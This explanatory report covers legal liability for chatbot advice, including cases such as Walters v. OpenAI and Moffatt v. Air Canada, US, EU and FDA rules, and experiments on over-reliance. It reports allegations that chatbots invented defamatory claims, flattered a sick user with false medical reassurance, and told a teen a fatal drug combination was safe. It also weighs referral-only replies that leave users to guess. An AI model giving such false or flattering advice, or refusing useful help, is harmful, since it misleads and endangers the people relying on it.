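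Courts do not always enforce clauses that limit liability. Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015 stops businesses from excluding or limiting liability for death or personal injury caused by their negligence, and American courts vary in how strictly they hold injured consumers to such terms. Arbitration can matter more in practice, because it takes the dispute away from judges and juries. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* describes a defamation suit against Microsoft that a court paused and sent to arbitration at the company's request.

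In October 2025 OpenAI rewrote its usage policies, and some news reports said ChatGPT would stop giving medical advice. The new rule forbids tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". The earlier rule required companies building on OpenAI's models to have a qualified professional review tailored legal, medical or financial advice, and to disclose that they had used AI. The new rule covers all of OpenAI's products, and that clause no longer mentions financial advice or disclosure. Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's work on health, said the model's behaviour had not changed.

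Read literally, OpenAI's policy seems to forbid people from asking only ChatGPT whether they can take ibuprofen with their other medication. But OpenAI's Model Spec, revised the same month, told its models to give informative answers to medical questions. In a lawsuit, OpenAI could cite the policy as evidence that the user had misused ChatGPT, and the user could reply that ChatGPT had answered the question without refusing.

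### Walters v. OpenAI

Warnings helped OpenAI win a defamation case in Georgia in 2025. As Tedone (2026) recounts in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT invented an allegation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money. Walters sued, and the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

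Under Georgia law, Walters had to show that a reader could reasonably have understood the statement as describing actual facts about him, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025). The court held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have believed the allegation without trying to verify it. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up, and he had seen repeated warnings, including one just below the box where he typed. As AEI notes, ChatGPT had also told him that it could not open the link he gave it and had no information about the period when the lawsuit began. Within about an hour and a half, he knew the summary was false.

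The court therefore relied on both standing disclaimers and warnings specific to that request. The ruling doesn't show that a standing disclaimer would have been enough for a reader with no other reason for doubt.

The warnings also helped OpenAI on the question of fault. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT knowing that it would make false statements. The court replied that this standard would make OpenAI liable for every error, however much care it took. The court also treated OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors and warn users as evidence against "actual malice", which public figures must prove in American defamation cases. So a disclaimer can show that a developer expected mistakes without showing that it was negligent.

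*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, cautions against drawing much from such a weak case. Walters admitted he had suffered no actual damages and did not rebut OpenAI's expert witness. The post also says that if disclaimers are enough to defeat defamation claims, there is little point in bringing one. A suit by Wolf River Electric, a solar company, may be a harder test of disclaimers. Haynes Boone reports that the company sued in Minnesota in March 2025 after an AI platform wrongly stated that the state's attorney general was suing it. Potential customers who read that statement could have had much less reason than Riehl to doubt it.

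The ibuprofen case would differ more basically, because the user took the tablets believing the answer, whereas Riehl disbelieved the answer and lost nothing. A developer could still argue that a reasonable person would have checked with a pharmacist. Experiments showing that most people ignore standing disclaimers would not necessarily defeat that argument, because the legal standard is what a reasonable person would do, and that may require more care than most people take.

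### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, took a much less demanding view of what a customer has to check. Jake Moffatt was booking flights after a grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot told Moffatt that customers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the airline did not give the discount after travel.

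To prove negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that:

- the airline owed them a duty of care
- the statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading
- the airline had made it negligently
- they had reasonably relied on it
- they had lost money as a result.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website.

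The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy, in effect referring the customer to a better source, but the tribunal still held the airline liable. It saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, and C$812.02 in total with interest and fees.

The tribunal in *Moffatt* did not decide whether a disclaimer would have protected Air Canada, because the airline claimed that its contract terms protected it but never produced them. The decision also came from a small-claims body and does not bind other courts. The case concerned an airline's own fares, on which the airline is an obvious authority, whereas a general chatbot is not an authority on a user's medical condition. *Moffatt* is most useful against a company whose chatbot gives wrong information about that company's own services.

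### Injuries and inadequate warnings

Neither ruling concerned physical injury, for which American product law has stricter requirements for warnings. A warning must normally describe the danger clearly enough for people to avoid it. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US product law by the American Law Institute, also says that a warning is no substitute for a reasonable safer design that would remove a significant risk the warning leaves in place. On this view, "I can make mistakes" would be a poor defence if the chatbot could have asked whether the user took a diuretic.

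Several lawsuits could test how courts apply these ideas to chatbots. In Tech Justice Law Project's *Winters Complaint* (2026), Scott Winters, who had recurring dizzy spells and unstable blood pressure, alleges that GPT-4o sent him several hundred messages of inaccurate, personalised medical advice. According to the complaint, the chatbot reassured him that he was "nowhere near" the point that leads to being permanently bedbound, and praised his "recliner-based micro-recovery". If the allegations are true, hundreds of messages about his own symptoms could have weakened the effect of a general disclaimer.

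Other plaintiffs argue that a chatbot can break the law by giving such advice at all. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* reports a suit alleging that ChatGPT violated California law when it advised a man on mental-health treatment. A disclaimer that the chatbot is not a doctor would be an odd defence, since the suit alleges that it gave medical advice without a licence.

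### The states' suits against OpenAI

The attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, in separate but coordinated cases. Their complaints share lawyers and large identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*), so the eight filings are not independent investigations.

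The states rely mainly on consumer protection law. According to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*, the states' core allegation is that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while accelerating its safety testing. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Iowa's suit also alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that Iowa accuses the company of failing to provide proper warnings or restrictions. Iowa's petition cites a suit by parents who say ChatGPT told their teenage son it was safe to combine drugs that led to his death.

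A disclaimer may protect a company less in these cases than it did in *Walters*. Riehl's knowledge mattered in *Walters* because the court had to decide how a reader in his position would understand one answer. In a deception case, the states can cite everything OpenAI told the public, and a small warning may not correct a misleading overall impression. But OpenAI can cite the same warnings as proof that it disclosed the risk of errors. The result could depend on whether a court thinks "ChatGPT can make mistakes" adequately describes the danger of following its medical advice.

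OpenAI's public reply, as quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users rather than to disclaimers. The company acknowledged that "no system can be perfect" and offered to work with states on policies for the whole industry. The measures it cited address the claims about children better than the claim about medical advice to adults.

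The states want civil penalties, damages, and court orders to change how ChatGPT operates, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Civil penalties punish the company but do not necessarily compensate the person whose kidneys failed. Florida had already sued in June, and Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that California followed in November. The states still have to prove their allegations.

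### When a clinician can review the advice

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software intended to diagnose or treat disease as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions, if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic devices.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines.
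3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for those recommendations independently, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

A program that warned a doctor not to prescribe ibuprofen, listed the patient's diuretic and linked to the relevant guidance could meet all four. A chatbot that gave the patient the same warning could not, because the exemption covers only advice to professionals. Its developer might instead claim that the chatbot has no medical purpose. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it described the product as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". The FDA can consider such a statement in deciding a product's purpose, but the statement doesn't settle the matter because the agency can also consider the product's design and advertising.

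The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026. Under the 2022 version, software that gave a doctor one specific recommendation generally did not qualify, while software that gave a list of options could. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device rules against software that meets the other conditions and gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. That seems sensible, because Spitzer and colleagues found in their study of radiologists that a list does not guarantee independent judgment.

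The condition about independent review is harder to apply when review is possible in theory but impractical. In its guidance, the FDA excludes software for time-critical decisions because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA also asks developers to explain the software's purpose, inputs, methods and supporting evidence in plain language. But software can meet the legal condition by enabling review, even if clinicians don't carry it out. Specialists spent about 15 seconds on each PreA report, which may be enough to spot an odd diagnosis but not to check the evidence for it.

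Showing the basis for an answer can also make a wrong answer more persuasive, as CORA's citations may have done for the dermatology doctors. A developer could therefore formally satisfy the condition by providing a page of citations that few doctors have time to read critically. Planting errors and measuring how many clinicians catch them under normal time pressure would give better evidence that independent review works.

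The exemption removes FDA oversight of the software as a device, but it does not make the developer immune from lawsuits or relieve the doctor of the duty to provide reasonable care.

### How jurors judge doctors who use AI

A doctor who rejects AI advice can face a greater legal risk than one who follows it. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer had 2,000 US adults read about a doctor whose treatment decision harmed a patient. An AI had recommended standard or non-standard care, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. Accepting advice to give standard care made the doctor look less liable, but a doctor who gave standard care against the AI's advice got no similar protection.

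Bernstein and colleagues (2025) found a related problem in radiology. They asked more than 1,300 US adults to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain bleed case, about 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had used no AI, and 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed. This rose to about 73% when the AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had overruled it. The share fell when participants learned how often the AI raised false alarms, so information about an AI's reliability can affect who gets blamed as well as how doctors use it.

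These results give doctors a reason to defer to the AI whether or not it is right. A hospital may tell its staff to use their own judgment, but a doctor who overrules the AI and makes a mistake may have to explain why. The participants read short descriptions, whereas real jurors would hear expert witnesses and deliberate, which could reduce the effect. Neither experiment tested whether a disclaimer or hedge on the AI's advice would make overruling it look more reasonable.

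### Human oversight in the EU

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A hospital could not meet that duty just by putting "final decision rests with the clinician" on the screen.

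Article 14 covers only high-risk systems. These include AI for emergency triage and many AI-based medical devices, but a general-purpose chatbot does not become high-risk just because someone asks it about ibuprofen. The article does not yet apply to high-risk systems either. The Act originally set start dates of August 2026 for the uses it lists and August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in 2026 both the Parliament and the member states backed new dates of December 2027 and August 2028.

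Article 14 also gives injured people no compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive is more important for that, and it explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states must write it into national law by December 9, 2026, and it covers products that companies put on the market after that date. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was negligent. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or causal link that the person has shown to be likely. It can also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, so a breach of Article 14 might eventually help a patient win.

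Under the directive, companies cannot use a contract to exclude or limit their liability to the injured person. Courts can consider a product's instructions and warnings when they decide how safe people could expect it to be, but according to the directive's preamble, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A court can still reduce the compensation if the injured person was also at fault, for example by ignoring a clear instruction not to combine ibuprofen with a diuretic.

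The largest uncertainty is whether bad advice counts as a defect in the software. The preamble also states that information is not a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled under the old directive that inaccurate health advice did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. A reader had been hurt after following a column that said to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours, when it should have said minutes. A developer could argue that a chatbot's answer resembles the column. The user could reply that a newspaper prints the same advice for everyone, while the chatbot's software generated this answer for them and failed to ask about their tablets. The user's argument seems stronger, but courts have not settled the point.

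### Who pays for the kidney damage

Suppose the kidney damage in the painkiller case costs $100,000. The likely outcome depends on where the user lives and who relied on the advice.

| Situation | Who would probably pay | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| US user sues the developer | The user bears the loss unless they prove negligence or a defective product | Whether the advice counts as a product, and whether the terms of use limit the claim |
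| Canadian user sues a pharmacy over its own chatbot | The pharmacy, if a court follows *Moffatt* | Whether a clear disclaimer would make reliance unreasonable |
| EU user sues the developer of a chatbot released after December 9, 2026 | The developer, if a court finds the software defective | Whether wrong advice is a defect or only information |
| US patient sues a doctor who followed an AI | The doctor or their insurer, if the care was negligent | Whether the doctor can recover some of the money from the developer |

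In American law, liability can depend on whether a claim concerns information or a product's design. In 1991 a federal appeals court held that the publisher of a mushroom guide was not liable to readers who became seriously ill after relying on it. But in 2025 a federal court in Florida let product claims against the chatbot company Character.AI proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. A user with kidney damage would therefore have a stronger case arguing that the chatbot was designed to answer without asking about diuretics than arguing that one sentence was wrong.

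In the United States, a user can lose most or all of their damages because of a disclaimer, even when the defendant is also at fault. Most states divide damages by fault. In a study by Nguyen and colleagues, mock jurors found a man who ignored a caution 64% at fault. With a $100,000 loss, he would recover $36,000 in states that reduce damages in proportion, and nothing in the many states that bar claims by people who were mostly at fault. Ignoring "Ask your pharmacist before you take it" could have the same effect, although a user who never learned that one of their tablets contained a diuretic would have a better excuse for not asking.

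## Ways to answer that leave the user able to decide

A user who never learned that one of their tablets contained a diuretic may have a good excuse in court, but it would be better to tell them how to find out. A chatbot could do this by giving a recommendation, the reason for any doubt, the fact that would change the recommendation, and a check that the user can carry out. Here is the painkiller reply rewritten in that form, as an illustration:

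> I'd hold off on ibuprofen for now and take paracetamol instead, at the dose on the packet, if it's normally safe for you. I'm unsure about ibuprofen because I don't know which blood-pressure tablets you take. Ibuprofen can damage the kidneys, especially if you also take a diuretic ("water pill"), and some tablets combine a diuretic with another drug. You should find the type of drug at the start of each tablet's leaflet. If any of them is a diuretic, or you have a heart, liver or kidney condition, I'd avoid ibuprofen unless a doctor or pharmacist who knows your medicines agrees. If you take only amlodipine, ibuprofen may be an option, and a pharmacist can confirm that by phone. You can also send me the names on the boxes.

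The user still has to read some labels, but they no longer have to work out which type of drug matters or what to do about the pain in the meantime. If ibuprofen would have been fine, most people lose little by following the recommendation to take paracetamol instead.

The assistant should choose the check as carefully as the recommendation. The leaflet for an ACE inhibitor can list diuretics among its interactions, so someone who only looked for the word "diuretic" might wrongly conclude that they take one. Even a careful user would be misled if the reply gave them the wrong fact to check.

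There is little direct evidence on whether people decide better with a reply like this, but some research supports including an easy check. *AI Watchdog* summarises five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. Reading a label is easy enough to meet that condition, but comparing clinical guidelines is not.

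This form also has drawbacks. It is much longer than "No. Take paracetamol instead", and Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer without making them better at judging whether it was correct. Readers may also assume that a reply listing several exceptions lists them all.

### Answering before the AI does

Another approach is to use cognitive forcing functions, which are designs that make people think before they can accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them with 199 people. For each photograph of a meal, participants had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. A simulated AI offered suggestions but picked the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time.

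Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. With the forcing designs, they had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

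The forcing designs reduced over-reliance but did not significantly improve overall accuracy. Judging from the averages, people's accuracy when the AI was right fell from roughly 72% to 67%, which cancelled most of the gain. The three designs also did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer having people answer first over making them wait briefly.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the immediate suggestions (2.95 versus 2.64 out of 5). When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A company that chose its design by user ratings could therefore pick one that catches fewer errors.

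Buçinca and colleagues also worry that forcing designs mostly help people who enjoy effortful thinking. The evidence is mixed. When the AI was wrong, the share who picked the right ingredient rose from 8% to 29% among people who enjoy such thinking and from 9% to 26% among the rest. The two groups differed clearly only when the answer also had to include the right replacement. But *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 people on psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the AI's influence, particularly among people who enjoy effortful thinking less.

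Answering first makes most sense for people who already know something about the question, such as the dermatology doctors who used CORA. Someone who asks a chatbot about drug interactions may only be able to guess. Asking them for something they know or can look up, such as the names of their tablets, would be more useful.

The kind of thinking a prompt encourages also matters. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step. Participants judged twice whether the work was ready. Between the two judgments, some identified what the AI had assumed in a particular step, some chose the most important step and imagined that it failed or changed, some did both, and a control group did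 neither.

The question about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and did not increase mental effort, although participants thought the "what if" prompt was more helpful. Combining the two prompts did not help further and may have made things worse. A chatbot could similarly state its main assumption, such as that the user takes no diuretic. This would be less work for the user but might be less effective, because participants in the experiment had to identify the assumption themselves.

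### Three interventions compared

Reducing over-reliance is of limited use if people also reject good advice. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) measured both effects in an experiment with 400 people. Participants answered two logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answers. The advice on the logic questions was wrong half the time.

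A control group saw plain advice. A second group saw the same advice with a disclaimer telling them to verify it. For a third, the researchers highlighted the words that the model had given a low probability. The fourth group received an "implicit answer", which gave the reasoning but left them to work out the answer.

These are the results for logic questions on which the advice differed from the person's first answer:

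| Form of advice | Switched to right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 56% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 63% |

Highlighting and implicit answers both made people significantly more likely to reject wrong advice. With either one, people also accepted right advice less often, but those drops could be due to chance. Bo and colleagues measured appropriate reliance by dividing the rate at which people followed right advice by the rate at which they followed wrong advice. Only the disclaimer raised this ratio significantly, from 1.17 to 1.62.

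This result is surprisingly good for a standing disclaimer, since disclaimers have done poorly in other experiments, but it is not robust. It was one of 36 comparisons, the researchers did not correct for the number of tests, and the disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio for the jars. None of the interventions significantly improved the accuracy of people's final answers.

In the jar task, implicit answers made people more likely to ignore good advice as well as bad. The researchers had removed the last step of the calculation, so participants had to do some arithmetic to find the suggested number. If any movement towards the advice counts as reliance, people resisted unhelpful advice 43% of the time, up from 15% with plain advice, but used helpful advice only 67% of the time, down from 91%. They also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they had spent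 on their first estimate. A partial answer that leaves the user to work out the conclusion could have a similar effect.

People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they had used the advice well. On the logic questions, it rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they rightly followed or rejected it.

### Evidence within reach

A chatbot can also make its answer easier to check by showing the evidence. Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to review an AI's verdicts on eight claims, half of which the AI had judged wrongly. Participants could use the verdict or ask for more research. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third only the verdict and a certainty score. Everyone could open two evidence documents in the same window.

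The explanations made no significant difference to how often people used the AI's verdict. Across all groups, people used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. Those given uncertainty explanations used the smallest share of wrong verdicts (32%), but also the smallest share of right ones (71%).

Participants said they used the evidence in 68% of their decisions, more than any other source of information, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. In earlier experiments that Warren and colleagues cite, only 10–28% of people clicked on links to outside sources. The difference suggests that a chatbot should quote the relevant lines of a leaflet instead of only linking to it. But these participants were doing a paid fact-checking task, and someone asking a chatbot about a sore back might be less thorough.

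The experiment also doesn't show how much the evidence reduced over-reliance, because every group had access to it. Participants who saw explanations opened fewer documents, so an explanation can partly replace the checking it is meant to support. The researchers told participants that the evidence was reasonably reliable and removed the names of its sources. Some participants then treated statistics as a sign of credibility, so a chatbot with bad sources could mislead them with statistics, whether by design or by mistake.

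When an answer is long, users also have to decide which parts to check. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a tool that marks doubtful phrases, sentences and passages, as well as statements that seem to conflict. It ranks them by how much they need checking, explains what might be wrong with each, and suggests a way to check it, such as a web search.

The researchers tested U-Lens with 18 people, aged 18 to 26, who had to prepare a chatbot's answer for a teammate and could make only five checks. Each person did the task once with U-Lens and once with a simpler display that labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. People wasted an average of 0.13 checks on statements that contained no error when they used U-Lens, compared with 1.75 when they used the labels. With U-Lens, they also finished in about 22 minutes instead of 29 and found the task less mentally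 demanding.

U-Lens helped people choose what to check, but it did not clearly help them judge what they found. They were right about 72.5% of the statements they checked with U-Lens and 62.5% with the labels, but the study was small and the difference could be due to chance. Participants also kept some independence, following the tool's main suggestion for how to check a statement only 48% of the time.

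The main danger of U-Lens is that users will ignore whatever it doesn't mark. One participant said of an error in an unmarked sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Six of the 18 participants worried about fragmented reading or a weaker grasp of the whole answer, and eight found the explanations too long or repetitive. U-Lens also can't mark a warning that the answer left out, such as one about diuretics.

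### Telling people who is responsible

Telling users that the decision is theirs might make them more careful. Matschak and colleagues suggested this but didn't test it. Liu and Wu (2026) tested something similar with doctors in China in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*. They randomly assigned 105 doctors to four groups, then excluded nine who failed attention checks, leaving 24 in each group.

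The doctors read ten cases adapted from China's medical licensing exam, five easy and five difficult. They diagnosed each case and rated their confidence, then saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and reasons. If the two diagnoses differed, the doctors could change theirs.

The control group had no special arrangement of responsibility. The full-responsibility group learned that the doctor alone was accountable, while the equal-responsibility group learned that doctors and the AI's developers shared accountability equally. In the "dynamic" group, messages about responsibility appeared when the doctor and the AI disagreed.

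| Group | Correct final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% | 0.040 |

Full responsibility made almost no difference to accuracy. The estimated gain was 0.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −8.9 to 9.8), so the trial could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. The result is still discouraging for disclaimers that only remind users that the decision is theirs.

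Equal responsibility lowered accuracy by 9.6 points, a drop that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07), but it significantly worsened the match between confidence and accuracy. Dynamic responsibility raised accuracy by 12.5 points (confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7) and significantly improved that match.

Liu and Wu define the confidence gap as the difference between a doctor's confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, and whether the diagnosis was right (1) or wrong (0). Doctors in the dynamic group got 28% of their diagnoses wrong. If the researchers had calculated the gap separately for each diagnosis, an average of 0.04 would mean that the doctors' confidence in their wrong diagnoses averaged no more than 0.14, even if they were completely certain of every right one, which is hard to believe. The researchers more likely compared each doctor's average confidence with that doctor's overall accuracy,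 in which case the result doesn't show that the doctors knew which diagnoses to doubt.

It is also unclear why the dynamic messages worked. Liu and Wu suggest that reminding doctors of their responsibility at the moment of disagreement encouraged them to check more carefully, and that sharing responsibility equally made them less careful. But they did not measure how responsible the doctors felt. They also give no accuracy figure for GPT-5.2 alone. Doctors in the dynamic and equal groups changed their diagnoses more often than doctors in the other two groups. If GPT-5.2 was usually right, the dynamic messages may have helped by persuading doctors to accept good advice rather than by making them more sceptical.

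The trial was small, the doctors knew which arrangement they had been assigned, and no real patient or lawsuit depended on their answers. The researchers registered their plan before collecting data, but added the study to a clinical trial registry only afterwards. They warn that repeated messages might lose their effect. The result supports testing prompts that appear when a user and an AI disagree, but many chatbot users have no initial opinion for the AI to disagree with.

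### When to commit and when to refer

A chatbot should answer without hedging when it is very likely to be right, or when a mistake would do little harm. Caveats about who wrote *Hamlet* only make the answer longer. If one missing fact would change the answer and the user can supply it, the chatbot should ask for it. Referring the user to a professional makes most sense when the user needs an examination, a test or a prescription, or when an error could do serious harm and a professional is much less likely to make it.

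The value of a referral depends on whether the user can reach anyone. Suppose, as in the earlier example about checking, that a wrong decision costs 200 units and a call to a pharmacist costs 15. Suppose also that the chatbot's recommendation is wrong 10% of the time, the pharmacist is wrong 1% of the time, and users left to guess are wrong 30% of the time. The expected cost per user is then:

| Reply | Everyone can reach a pharmacist | Half can | Nobody can |
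|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Referral only | 17 | 38.5 | 60 |
| Recommendation and referral | 17 | 18.5 | 20 |

The table is based on the assumption that people follow a referral if they can, and otherwise follow the recommendation if there is one, or guess. For someone with no access to a professional, a referral alone is the worst of the three replies, because it leaves them to guess. Adding a recommendation helps them without making the reply worse for people who can ring a pharmacist.

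A referral can help someone who can't easily follow it if it tells them how serious the problem is. "You need a hospital today" might persuade a person to make a long journey or borrow money for the fare. But when a chatbot refers nearly everyone, a referral tells the user less about how serious their problem is. A good referral therefore includes how soon the user needs help, whom to ask and what to do until then. It can also give the user a question to ask, such as "Do any of these tablets contain a diuretic?", which makes the call quicker and harder to misunderstand.

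### Would firmer answers make over-reliance worse?

First-person hedges could help users decide for themselves, since such hedges reduced over-reliance in the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues. Ibrahim and colleagues write that errors become harder to detect as AI improves, because its output becomes more convincing.

A recommendation might also stop people from calling the pharmacist. Suppose that a wrong decision means a loss of 2,000 units instead of 200, and that everyone can reach a pharmacist. The average loss per user would be 35 units with a referral alone and 200 with a recommendation that stopped everyone from calling. In that case the objection is right, and the chatbot should insist on the call. But if only half of users could reach a pharmacist, the average loss with a referral alone would be about 318 units, so the recommendation would be better even if it stopped everyone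 from calling.

The best response to the objection is that a useful answer doesn't have to sound certain about everything. The rewritten reply gives firm advice about waiting, because waiting is safe for most people, and openly states the uncertainty about ibuprofen. It ties that uncertainty to a fact the user can find out.

That reply to the objection is much weaker for a model that can't identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong. If a developer simply told such a model to be more decisive, it would state both its right and wrong answers more firmly. It might also invent a plausible reason for doubt and send the user to check the wrong thing. Before asking a model to commit more often, a developer would need to measure how often its recommendations are wrong and whether its stated doubts identify the errors.
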